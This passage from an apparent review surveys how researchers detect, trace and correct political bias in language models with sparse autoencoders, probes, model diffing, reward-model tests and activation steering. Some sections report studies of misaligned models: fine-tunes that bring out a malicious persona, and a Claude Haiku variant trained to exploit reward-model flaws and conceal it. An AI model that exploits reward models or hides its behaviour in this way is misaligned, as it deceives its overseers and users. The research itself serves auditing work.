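The features' 0.041 is what remains after a near-cancellation. On a typical prompt, about 34 features pushed the score to the right by a total of 0.232, and about 30 pushed it to the left by 0.191. The largest single contribution came from feature 32143, with an average activation of 1.2 and an alignment of 0.027 with the partisan direction:

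1.2 × 0.027 ≈ 0.03

The tweets that activate this feature most cover subjects as different as Hamas, election reform and fentanyl, but they share a format of numbered points, cited statistics and formal, investigative language. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam counted. Post-training had taught Llama to answer in a similar format, and this format made its answers score as slightly Republican.

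This is a good example of a probe measuring style instead of politics. Tam's explanation of the larger part, 0.114, is less convincing. Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican ones 0.080, so no mixture of the two could average 0.114 on the same scale. The SAE also only divides the score into parts, and the activations would have the same projection onto the partisan direction without it.

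A simpler check would be to average the scores of the non-political prompts. If questions about steak and evolution also score around 0.169, then 0.169 is the neutral point for this kind of prompt, and only a score that differs from it could indicate a lean.

### Whether post-training cut the connection

Post-training seems to have made the model's text less sensitive to small pushes, but it did not sever the connection between the partisan direction and the text. In Tam's earlier experiments, steering this same post-trained model along the full partisan direction produced partisan text. The single-feature pushes in Tam's comparison were much smaller. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the score by 1.46, while the full direction moved it by 12.00, about eight times as far.

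Steering with a single feature may also have had some effect. When Tam steered the post-trained model towards progressive advocacy, it wrote that diversity programs address "historical and systemic barriers". When steered with the anti-Biden feature, it wrote about respecting employees' differences. Tam calls this a subtle change of framing and still counts both texts as non-partisan, but consistent differences in framing are what an audit of viewpoint bias is meant to detect.

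Another limitation is that Tam trained the probe only on the post-trained model. Tam warns that the base model's scores may therefore not measure partisanship. A second probe, trained on the base model, would show whether that model represents party along a different direction.

Prompt formatting could also explain part of the narrowing. The post-trained model's outputs read like replies to a user, so Tam may have put the sentences into the model's chat format. If so, every prompt would have ended with the same few formatting tokens. That would make the activations more alike whatever the subject, and would help explain why the post-trained model used so few different features. Giving both versions identical text would settle this.

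Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and many newer models go through reinforcement learning. Tam points out that a developer who wants a distinctive editorial voice, as xAI does for Grok, would probably produce a different internal pattern.

Even the weaker conclusion is useful to a developer, because it means the correction should target when and how the model uses its knowledge of partisan language, not the knowledge itself. The result also suggests that a model with neutral default answers can become partisan again if something in the conversation, such as signs of the user's politics, shifts its activations far enough.

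### The preferences of reward models

Tam's comparison treats all of post-training as one step, but researchers can separately test one component that many developers use, the reward model. A reward model scores answers so that further training can make high-scoring answers more likely. It learns from pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the better one. The raters may be people or other models, and Anthropic used feedback from both to train Claude Opus 4.6.

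If a reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the standard training method assumes that a rater will prefer the first with probability

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

When a standard reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 0.5 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 62%. A small lean can matter if training applies it to thousands of political answers.

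Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. They were following up a 2023 study by Santurkar and others, in which base models leaned right and then moved left after fine-tuning. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, but the gap varied greatly by topic. In a regression across the models, left-leaning statements scored about 1.4 points higher on climate change, while right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 points higher on taxation.

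The researchers then tested whether training for truthfulness could produce such a lean. They removed the few political examples from four collections of true and false statements on subjects such as science and everyday facts. They then trained reward models on each collection, starting from three sizes of Pythia, an open base model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still preferred left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further. A simple model that used only short word sequences showed a similar pattern on one collection but not on the other three, so quirks of wording probably don't explain most of the effect.

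Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Since the training examples contained almost no politics, the most likely source is associations that Pythia learned in pretraining, such as one between scientific language and left-leaning positions. If so, a political slant can first appear in post-training even though the associations behind it come from pretraining, and removing political examples from the post-training data would not prevent it.

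The test itself may account for some of the lean. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive. On climate change, a left-leaning statement may score higher because it is more accurate. Reward models normally score answers to a request, not isolated statements, so a developer could get a more relevant result by having the reward model score equally good answers to opposing requests from the original audit.

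Later work makes it harder to say that reward models simply lean left. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 survey questions, converted the scores to probabilities and measured how closely they matched the answers of 60 US demographic groups. Fulay and colleagues had also studied at least one of the seven models, UltraRM. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. The order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

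Finished assistants give a different result on similar questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that all six assistants were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on a majority of survey items (57% to 63%). Elle's measure may be part of the reason for the difference. A reward model with only weak preferences spreads its probability over many answers, so on this measure it will be close to any group whose members disagree with each other, even if it doesn't favour that group's opinions.

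Neither Fulay and colleagues nor Elle trained an assistant with these reward models to see whether the lean carried over. Their evidence makes preferences a plausible source of viewpoint bias, particularly on climate change, but a developer would need to compare the assistant before and after training with the developer's own reward model.

### What a fine-tune raises and lowers

Comparing two versions of a model feature by feature is a form of model diffing. OpenAI found its misaligned-persona feature this way. In the paper behind that result, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. The model then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. They searched for the cause in four steps:

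1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and record the SAE features.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
3. Steer with the top features, up in the original model and down in the fine-tuned one, to see which change the behaviour.
4. Read the passages that activate those features most.

This reduced about 2.1 million features to 1,000 and then to ten. The strongest was the misaligned persona, which the paper calls "toxic persona". Several of the others represented sarcasm.

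The researchers trained their SAE on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, so its features represent concepts that the model had probably learned before fine-tuning. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including nasty ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes a nasty character more active because such a character would give that advice. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so this result also suggests that the model was using something it had already learned.

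Partisan voices could work the same way, though the experiments didn't test them. A base model can already write as a Republican or a Democrat. Fine-tuning it on one side's articles about energy might also make it more likely to use that side's voice when writing about immigration. The developer would then find nothing about immigration in the fine-tuning data, even though that data caused the slant.

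The pattern of active features can help identify which dataset was responsible. Training on obviously wrong advice mainly raised features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice raised one for understatement. Features can also reveal a problem before it appears in the model's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the misaligned-persona feature rose noticeably at 5% bad data, although the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared at about 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for computer code. A developer could track political features in the same way during training if causal tests had already linked them to slanted answers.

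After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time, and training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced this to 0.1%. A slant that a narrow fine-tune has recently added might be just as easy to remove, but this result is weak evidence about slants from broader training.

Features that weaken during training can matter as much as those that strengthen. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI examined the features that training on bad advice had weakened most. The feature with the largest drop is normally active at the start of every assistant reply and on clear, practical explanations. Restoring it by steering brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the affected models. But weakening such features in the original model often did little harm, which suggests that they are not the only safeguard against bad behaviour. With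 viewpoint bias, the equivalent might be a feature for counterarguments that has become weaker on one side's requests, which a search limited to strengthened features would miss.

### Traces of a narrow fine-tune

A developer who doesn't know what a model was fine-tuned on can sometimes read it from the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe a simple method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

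δ = average of (h after − h before)

The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the difference, δ, still reflected it. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, δ corresponded to words like "culinary". When the researchers added a multiple of δ to the model's activations, the model responded to a request for a joke with text about baking methods.

They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An agent built on GPT-5 had to work out the purpose of each fine-tune. With the information from δ and five questions to the models, it got the general purpose right 91% of the time. Without δ, it was right 39% of the time, even with 50 questions. The method also worked when they compared the fine-tuned models with the base model, so ordinary post-training in between didn't hide the later fine-tune.

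The traces seem to come from overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a theme, so the model learns to represent that theme constantly, even on unrelated text. Mixing in unrelated data weakens the effect, and when the researchers added as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

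The method therefore suits cases such as a business fine-tuning an open model on its own one-sided articles. If δ points to a political theme, the developer has good reason to investigate the fine-tuning data. If it doesn't, the slant could still come from broad post-training or from a narrow dataset mixed with other text.

Investigators often test their tools on models that they have deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. These results suggest that such models may be much easier to diagnose than a commercial assistant, so finding a planted political bias would not show that the same tool can find one that arose in ordinary training.

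### Comparing models from different companies

Sometimes no earlier version of a model is available. An investigator can then compare it with a model from another company, but the two have different activations, sometimes even of different lengths. A crosscoder gets around this. It is an SAE trained on two models at once, and it gives each feature one direction in model A and another in model B. If the lengths of these directions are |dᴬ| and |dᴮ|, the ratio

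|dᴬ| / (|dᴬ| + |dᴮ|)

is close to 1 for a feature found only in A, close to 0 for one found only in B and about 0.5 for one they share.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss differences between models, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the training error more than a feature that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved feature can't help reconstruct the other model's activations. They trained this version on 100 million matched pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, half from web text and half from chats.

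One feature reserved for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up made it write something close to propaganda, and turning it down made it give a more truthful answer. The researchers also found narrower features for the sovereignty of Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong and the claim that China uses loans as a "debt trap". A feature reserved for Llama represented American exceptionalism, and turning it up made Llama assert American superiority where it had given a balanced answer before.

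Jiralerspong and Bricken measured the two main features on 30 prompts each, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge. Each feature strongly changed the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other model. On prompts about other countries, steering made Qwen bring up the Chinese Communist Party and made Llama bring up America, so the features probably don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

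The evidence is better for the Chinese feature than for the American one. Turning the Chinese feature down removed censorship that Qwen showed by default, so the feature seems to contribute to Qwen's normal behaviour. The crosscoder also found this feature in every training run, but it found the American feature in only two of three runs with different random starting points. Llama's default answer was already balanced, and turning the American feature down had no interpretable effect. The American feature is evidence that Llama can be pushed into American exceptionalism, but not that its ordinary answers have this bias.

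Earlier research had suggested looking for ideological features, and the researchers narrowed the candidates to those with potentially worrying descriptions. Most features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

A crosscoder between two companies' models also can't show which stage of training produced a feature. Llama and Qwen differ in their pretraining text, their post-training and much else, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. They found a similar pro-party feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so the two findings aren't independent. The natural next step would be a crosscoder between Qwen's base and post-trained versions, but in preliminary experiments the method struggled to compare a base model with its fine-tune. It would probably be easier to measure the activity of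 the direction already found in the base model, as Tam did for party, with the same caution about using one model's direction on another.

### From a feature back to the training data

Even after identifying the stage, the developer still has a very large amount of data to search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues narrowed such a search using descriptions of a model's activations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. They used their natural language autoencoder to generate descriptions for five of these conversations. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model began writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

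In the Russian case, the descriptions indicated that the model was already representing the user as a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared in the request. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

The model was settling on a language without good reason in the text, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. If someone had translated non-English requests into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's "real" language from tiny cues. The researchers searched the fine-tuning data and found such examples.

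This explanation is convincing because the data matched the prediction, although retraining without those examples would be a stronger test. The case was also easier to trace than most political ones. A Russian answer to an English question is easy to spot, both in the model's output and in the training data. A political slant might come from thousands of examples that are each slightly less helpful to conservatives, and none of them would look wrong on its own.

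Another experiment by the same researchers shows how a wrong assumption about the stage can mislead a search. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. During a pretraining stage, it was trained on invented documents about a study listing 52 such flaws. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught it to exploit most of them and to hide this. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the root cause of this behavior.

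Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the training data. Agents with all the data mostly searched the post-training data, apparently because they expected the problem to start there. Those limited to pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could sometimes identify the cause without access to training data, because its descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known flaws in reward models.

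To trace viewpoint bias, a developer could start with whatever the descriptions repeatedly mention before an answer becomes slanted. If they repeatedly mention a conservative user, the developer could search both pretraining and post-training data for text in which such users get shorter or more evasive replies. To test whether those examples caused the bias, the developer would then retrain a copy of the model without them, or with better answers in their place, and rerun the original pairs. If the gap between the two sides doesn't shrink, the examples were probably not the main cause.

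## Steering features while the model runs

Once ablation and steering tests have shown that a feature causes biased answers, steering that feature is also the quickest way to correct them. The developer applies the same change to every request, without needing to retrain the model or know where the bias came from, and can easily adjust the change or switch it off. The correction is only useful, though, if it changes the slant and leaves most other behaviour alone.

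Most tests of feature steering use small open models. The most detailed published test on a commercial model is Anthropic's October 2024 experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiment

The researchers chose 29 features from the dictionary of about 34 million described earlier. They based the choice on the passages that activate each feature, not on its effects on the model's answers. The features include left-wing politics, opposition to abortion, immigrants taking jobs from native workers, political neutrality, ageism, gender stereotypes, refusal and Asian food. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) lists all 29. Two are labeled "republicanism", which could refer to the US party or to the political philosophy, so the left-wing feature has no clear right-wing counterpart.

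They steered with one feature at a time, at strengths from −20 to 20, and ran four tests:

- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge
- BBQ, a benchmark of nine kinds of social bias
- Multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, written by a language model

They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated how often the model chose each option.

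Steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to MMLU scores for any of the 29 features tested. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply. Results on PubMedQA were similar. Strong steering also damaged the model's writing. When asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature for awareness of gender bias set to 5, it used "she" and added a note about male nurses. At 12, it wrote about elementary school teachers in broken English. Anthropic therefore looked for changes in bias only between −5 and 5.

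Within that range, the political features had large effects. Raising the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion choices by 50%, and raising the left-wing feature reduced them by 47%. The left-wing feature also reduced anti-immigration choices by 25%, as did a feature for awareness of discrimination. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration choices by 21.6%, while the feature for immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%, so a developer who relied on the labels would have picked the wrong feature for immigration.

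These political figures are in percentage points. Anthropic describes the left-wing feature's effect on immigration both as a 25% decrease and as a drop from 25% to near zero, and both can be true only if the decrease is in points. The changes are measured across the whole steering range from −5 to 5, but a correction would start at 0 and go in one direction, so it would probably achieve only part of the 50 points.

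### What a score of 50% means

Steering with a political neutrality feature raised anti-abortion choices from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality on the issue. That may be right, but a model would also score 50% if steering made it choose at random, or if it always chose the first option and each side came first half the time. The test records only the model's choices, so its results fit all three explanations. The stable MMLU scores make a general loss of ability unlikely, but a model can answer factual questions correctly and still choose at random on questions of value.

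It's also unclear whether 50% is the neutral score. In a separate experiment, the researchers told Claude to take a balanced view of immigration, and it chose anti-immigration options 24.2% of the time. When told to have mixed feelings about abortion, it chose anti-abortion options 46.5% of the time. Either the instruction to be balanced failed on immigration, or the neutral score depends on how the options are worded.

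A third possibility is that the neutrality feature pushes answers to the right, since it also raised anti-immigration choices by 24 points. To find out, a developer could reverse the order of the options, check whether the model's choices are consistent across samples, and read its longer answers on the same issues.

### Effects on social bias

A typical BBQ question describes a meeting between a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old and asks which of them forgot about it. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. In about half of the questions, the text does contain the answer.

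Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives", tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. Raising "multiple perspectives" from 0 to 5 cut the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy, possibly because it made the model less willing to commit to an answer. That reluctance would help when the right answer is "can't be determined" and hurt when the text gives the answer. On a political request, it could produce the polite non-answers that Anthropic's later paired-prompts test penalizes.

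Raising the feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. It may increase bias by making the model bring up gender where it isn't relevant. Anthropic doesn't specify whether changes in BBQ scores are in percentage points or relative to the starting score. If the starting score were 20%, for example, an increase of 13% could mean a rise to 33% or to 22.6%.

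### Prompting the same model

The researchers also tried to shift Claude's answers with ordinary instructions. They wrote five instructions for each topic, from strongly in favour to strongly against, and measured the effect of each on both topics. The table compares opposing instructions with the anti-abortion feature, showing all changes in percentage points.

| Change made | Anti-abortion choices | Anti-immigration choices |
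|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature raised from −5 to 5 | +50 | +21.6 |
| Moderate abortion prompt changed from for to against | +70.2 | +35.2 |
| Strong abortion prompt changed from for to against | +55.0 | +7.6 |
| Moderate immigration prompt changed from for to against | +22.3 | +47.6 |
| Strong immigration prompt changed from for to against | +12.3 | +48.8 |

Steering with the anti-abortion feature affected the other topic 43% as much as it affected abortion. The figure was about 50% for the moderate prompts and 14% to 25% for the strong ones. Anthropic concludes that prompting and steering were about equally precise. The strong prompts were more precise than the anti-abortion feature here, though five prompts per topic is a small sample. Prompts could also be unpredictable, as when the strongest anti-abortion prompt produced fewer anti-abortion choices (68%) than the moderate one (83%).

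An instruction about abortion changes the model's answers about immigration, which also helps to explain why steering has side effects. The instruction probably does this because the model has learned that Americans who oppose abortion often want less immigration too. Overlap between dictionary directions can't be the reason, since a prompt doesn't edit any direction in the model. Some of the anti-abortion feature's effect on immigration may come from the same learned association. If so, the larger SAE that Anthropic suggests might not remove that part of the effect.

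### AxBench

Anthropic's comparison covers one model and two topics. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a much larger scale, using the assistant versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It covered two layers in each model and 500 concepts per layer, taken from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features.

For each concept, the model had to follow ten everyday instructions while working the concept into its answers. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

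3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall. This scoring penalises steering that inserts the concept but ruins the answer. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on five of the instructions and tested it on the other five. They also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text.

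| Method | Detecting concepts (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best by a wide margin, beating SAE features on 94.5% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. It scored about 1.07 on the larger model. Increasing the strength of any steering method made the model follow instructions less well.

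Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. This matters for political bias because Tam, like Kim and colleagues, steered with probe directions. The results suggest that a developer should consider finding the slant with a probe but steering with the difference between averages.

AxBench is a limited guide to correcting bias for two reasons. It tests whether a method can insert a concept, such as baseball, whereas a developer correcting a slant usually wants to remove something or make the model treat two sides alike. Also, many of the Neuronpedia labels describe single words rather than abstract ideas, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the SAE scores.

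Another objection is that the comparison favours prompting, because developers train models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, raise this point but accept that it matters little in most practical applications. A developer needs the method that works, even if training gave it an advantage. A better argument for steering, which AxBench didn't test, is that users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions, while a change to the activations isn't part of the conversation.

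### Choosing features that steer

Several later papers argue that AxBench made SAEs look worse than they are by using the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which reflect words the model has read, from output features, which affect the words it writes. Few features are strongly both. Input features are more common in early layers and output features in late ones.

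They identify output features with a single extra run of the model. They first list the words that the feature's direction should promote, then amplify the feature on a neutral opening, "In my experience,". The output score is the resulting increase in

p × (1 − r/V)

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked word on the list, r is its rank among all possible next words and V is the size of the vocabulary. A feature for "hair" scored 0.81, and at the right strength it made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. A feature that was active on the word "primary" scored almost zero. Amplifying it did nothing until the model started repeating "school".

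In Arad and colleagues' tests on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). The filtered scores are about three times what Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs, but the filter explains only part of that difference, because the unfiltered scores were already higher than Wu's. Prompting still scores about twice as high as the filtered features.

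The filter also drops the concepts whose features score badly, so the higher average covers an easier set of concepts. This is a serious limitation for bias correction, because a developer who wants to change answers on immigration can't switch to an easier concept. The output score may show only that the available immigration feature won't work. Even that would be useful, because the developer could avoid relying on features like the one that barely affected Claude's immigration answers.

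Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched features of the same Gemma model to the tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that includes one on politics. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

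Prompting still scored higher overall. Steering had nearly caught up on including the concept, which suggests that most of the remaining gap comes from writing less fluently or following the instruction less closely. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

A clear label doesn't guarantee good steering either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE on the accuracy of its feature descriptions and on steering with AxBench's method. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

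The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next word. They measured this as the change in −ln p, where p is the probability of the most likely next word. For example, if p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, −ln p falls from 0.69 to 0.11, a change of −0.59. They considered a feature promising if the change was large in either direction.

This raised average steering scores from 0.133 to 0.328 for the smaller Gemma model, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 for the larger Gemma model. The paper reports an average gain of 52.5% over Arad and colleagues' method, but its scores imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

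This result means that a developer shouldn't choose an SAE for steering by how readable its features are. It compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show that a vague feature steers as well as a clearly labelled one from the same SAE. A developer can use the confidence measure to find features with strong effects, but it doesn't measure what those features do to the text, so the developer still has to check that the effect is the one they want.

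Steering with several related features may help, because an SAE often splits a concept across them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour isn't the best approach. Features whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well.

### Political stance in other languages

A correction for a deployed model has to work in every language the model supports. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested whether political directions found in English carry over. They first trained probes on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts to find the 256 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of the total, that best separated the two. For each head, the steering direction v is the difference between the average activations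 for the two groups, scaled to length 1. The researchers added

α × σ × v

to the head's output, where σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along v.

On the Political Compass quiz, steering shifted the model's English answers as intended with all 11 wordings of the prompt tested. The same English steering directions also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

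However, steering made many answers in other languages unusable. The table shows the average number of refusals and irrelevant answers to the quiz's 62 statements, at α = 25.

| Language | No steering | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
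| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

In Turkish, steering towards liberal positions ruined more than half of the model's answers, while steering towards conservative positions ruined almost none. In Romanian, conservative steering did more damage. A developer who tested the correction only in English would miss this. Uneven losses could also create a new viewpoint bias. They make the quiz results for these languages harder to interpret, because missing answers can also change the model's position.

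Since σ is a standard deviation, α = 25 shifts each chosen head's output 25 standard deviations along its political direction, far beyond its range on normal text. The experiment therefore shows that steering this strong along English directions can force a change of stance in other languages. A weaker correction might do less damage, but it might also have much less effect.

### Steering vectors against social bias

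Steering compares better with prompting in research on social bias. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) made a steering vector for Mistral 7B for each of eight BBQ categories, such as age, race and religion. Each vector came from 300 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same BBQ question, one with a more stereotypical answer filled in and the other with a less stereotypical one. They differed only in the letter of the answer, so topic and vocabulary couldn't affect the vector's direction.

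The vectors raised average accuracy on new BBQ questions from 52.1% to 65.0% but lowered the MMLU score by 3.9 points. An instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes raised BBQ accuracy by 8.9 points, and fine-tuning on the same data raised it by 6.2. The vectors also helped on CLEAR-Bias, a benchmark that uses tricks to provoke stereotypes. On StereoSet, which measures the probability the model assigns to stereotypical sentences, fine-tuning did better than the vectors, and the religion vector made the model slightly worse than no correction.

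The alternatives were weak, so this contradicts AxBench less than it might seem. The fairness instruction cut the model's MMLU score from 50.7% to 34.4%, and fine-tuning cut it to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A well-written prompt or a careful fine-tune shouldn't do that much damage. The researchers also tuned the layer and strength of each vector but tried only one instruction.

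The method's matched pairs still make it a good template for political work. For each of a set of conservative requests, a developer could pair an engaged answer with an evasive one, then use the average difference in the model's activations as the steering direction. The resulting vector would represent evasiveness, which is closer to the bias than a direction for conservatism.

### Steering only the response

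Anthropic steered on every token, including those in the user's question. This can change how the model interprets the question as well as how it answers. If the developer amplifies a feature for conservative views while the model processes a neutral question, the model may treat the user as a conservative and adapt its answer. The measured effect then combines a change in the model's own stance with an adjustment to views the user didn't express.

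Anthropic suggests steering only on the tokens of the response. This leaves the activations on the question unchanged, so the model can still use them while it writes. The method would suit essays and explanations better than multiple-choice tests, because a model chooses the first token of its answer from the activations on the last token of the prompt. If the answer is a single letter, steering that starts after the prompt comes too late to affect it, so the developer would have to steer on the prompt's last token too.

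Anthropic also suggests multiplying a feature's strength instead of adding a constant to it. Halving a feature with a strength of 2 brings it down to 1, and halving an inactive feature changes nothing. Adding a constant can overshoot zero and put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Multiplication avoids this, but it can't introduce something missing, such as counterarguments. Anthropic didn't test either suggestion.

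### Steering only when a condition holds

Constant steering also changes answers that were already fine. Conditional steering avoids this by first checking the activations for a sign that the correction is needed. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a widely used version, CAST, to make models refuse only certain kinds of requests. It uses two directions, a condition vector c and a behaviour vector v:

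if cos(h, c) > θ, then h → h + αv

Here cos(h, c) is the cosine similarity between the activation h and c. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The developer chooses the threshold θ. CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST adds v throughout the response. The results depend heavily on settings such as the threshold.

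The condition can also determine the direction of steering. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) studies models that judge an argument by its content instead of its logical validity. It steers one way when the activations suggest a valid argument and the other way when they suggest an invalid one. A refined version of CAST raised the accuracy of a small Llama model by up to 15 points. For viewpoint bias, a developer could similarly steer the model toward fuller answers to requests from the disadvantaged side and leave its answers to the other side unchanged.

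The best evidence that it helps to steer only when a condition is met comes from research on social bias. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise from a model's activations when the model was about to give a stereotypical answer. When the classifier gave a probability of bias above 50%, the researchers added a debiasing vector calculated from only 110 pairs of examples. They tested this on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

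| Model | BBQ accuracy without steering | With constant steering | With conditional steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

Constant steering was worse than no steering for Llama 3 and Mistral. Conditional steering raised accuracy in all six models and changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.4 points.

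The BBQ gains are probably too high, because Li and colleagues trained the classifier on most of the questions they later used to test it. The stable MMLU scores are also less impressive than they look, because the classifier's training data included MMLU questions. But accuracy also rose in all six models on UNQOVER, a separate set of questions about stereotypes. For Llama 3, it rose from 20.8% to 58.0%. The improvement was smaller in open-ended writing, which is closer to most political requests. GPT-4 rated the models' texts for stereotyping on a scale from 0 to 100, and the score fell by 6.1 points for the larger Vicuna model but by only 0.2 for Llama 3.

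Newer methods are more selective. *GAPS* (2026) points out that earlier conditional methods change every entry of the activation whenever they intervene. Its method determines separately for each entry, at each step of the response, whether to steer it.

Steering only when a detector flags a request as political can itself treat viewpoints unequally. If the detector flags "death tax" but not "estate tax", steering will correct the model's answers to conservatives and leave its answers to liberals unchanged. The developer therefore has to measure how often the detector flags each side of matched requests before measuring how steering changes the answers.

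## Editing or retraining the model

Steering has to run on every request, and a developer who releases a model's weights can't make other people keep it switched on. A lasting correction changes the model itself, usually through more training. A developer can retrain a model without looking inside it, by rewarding more even-handed answers. Internal analysis is therefore worth doing only if it makes the correction more precise, for example by showing which neurons to leave unchanged or which training examples teach the slant.

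### Freezing neurons during fine-tuning

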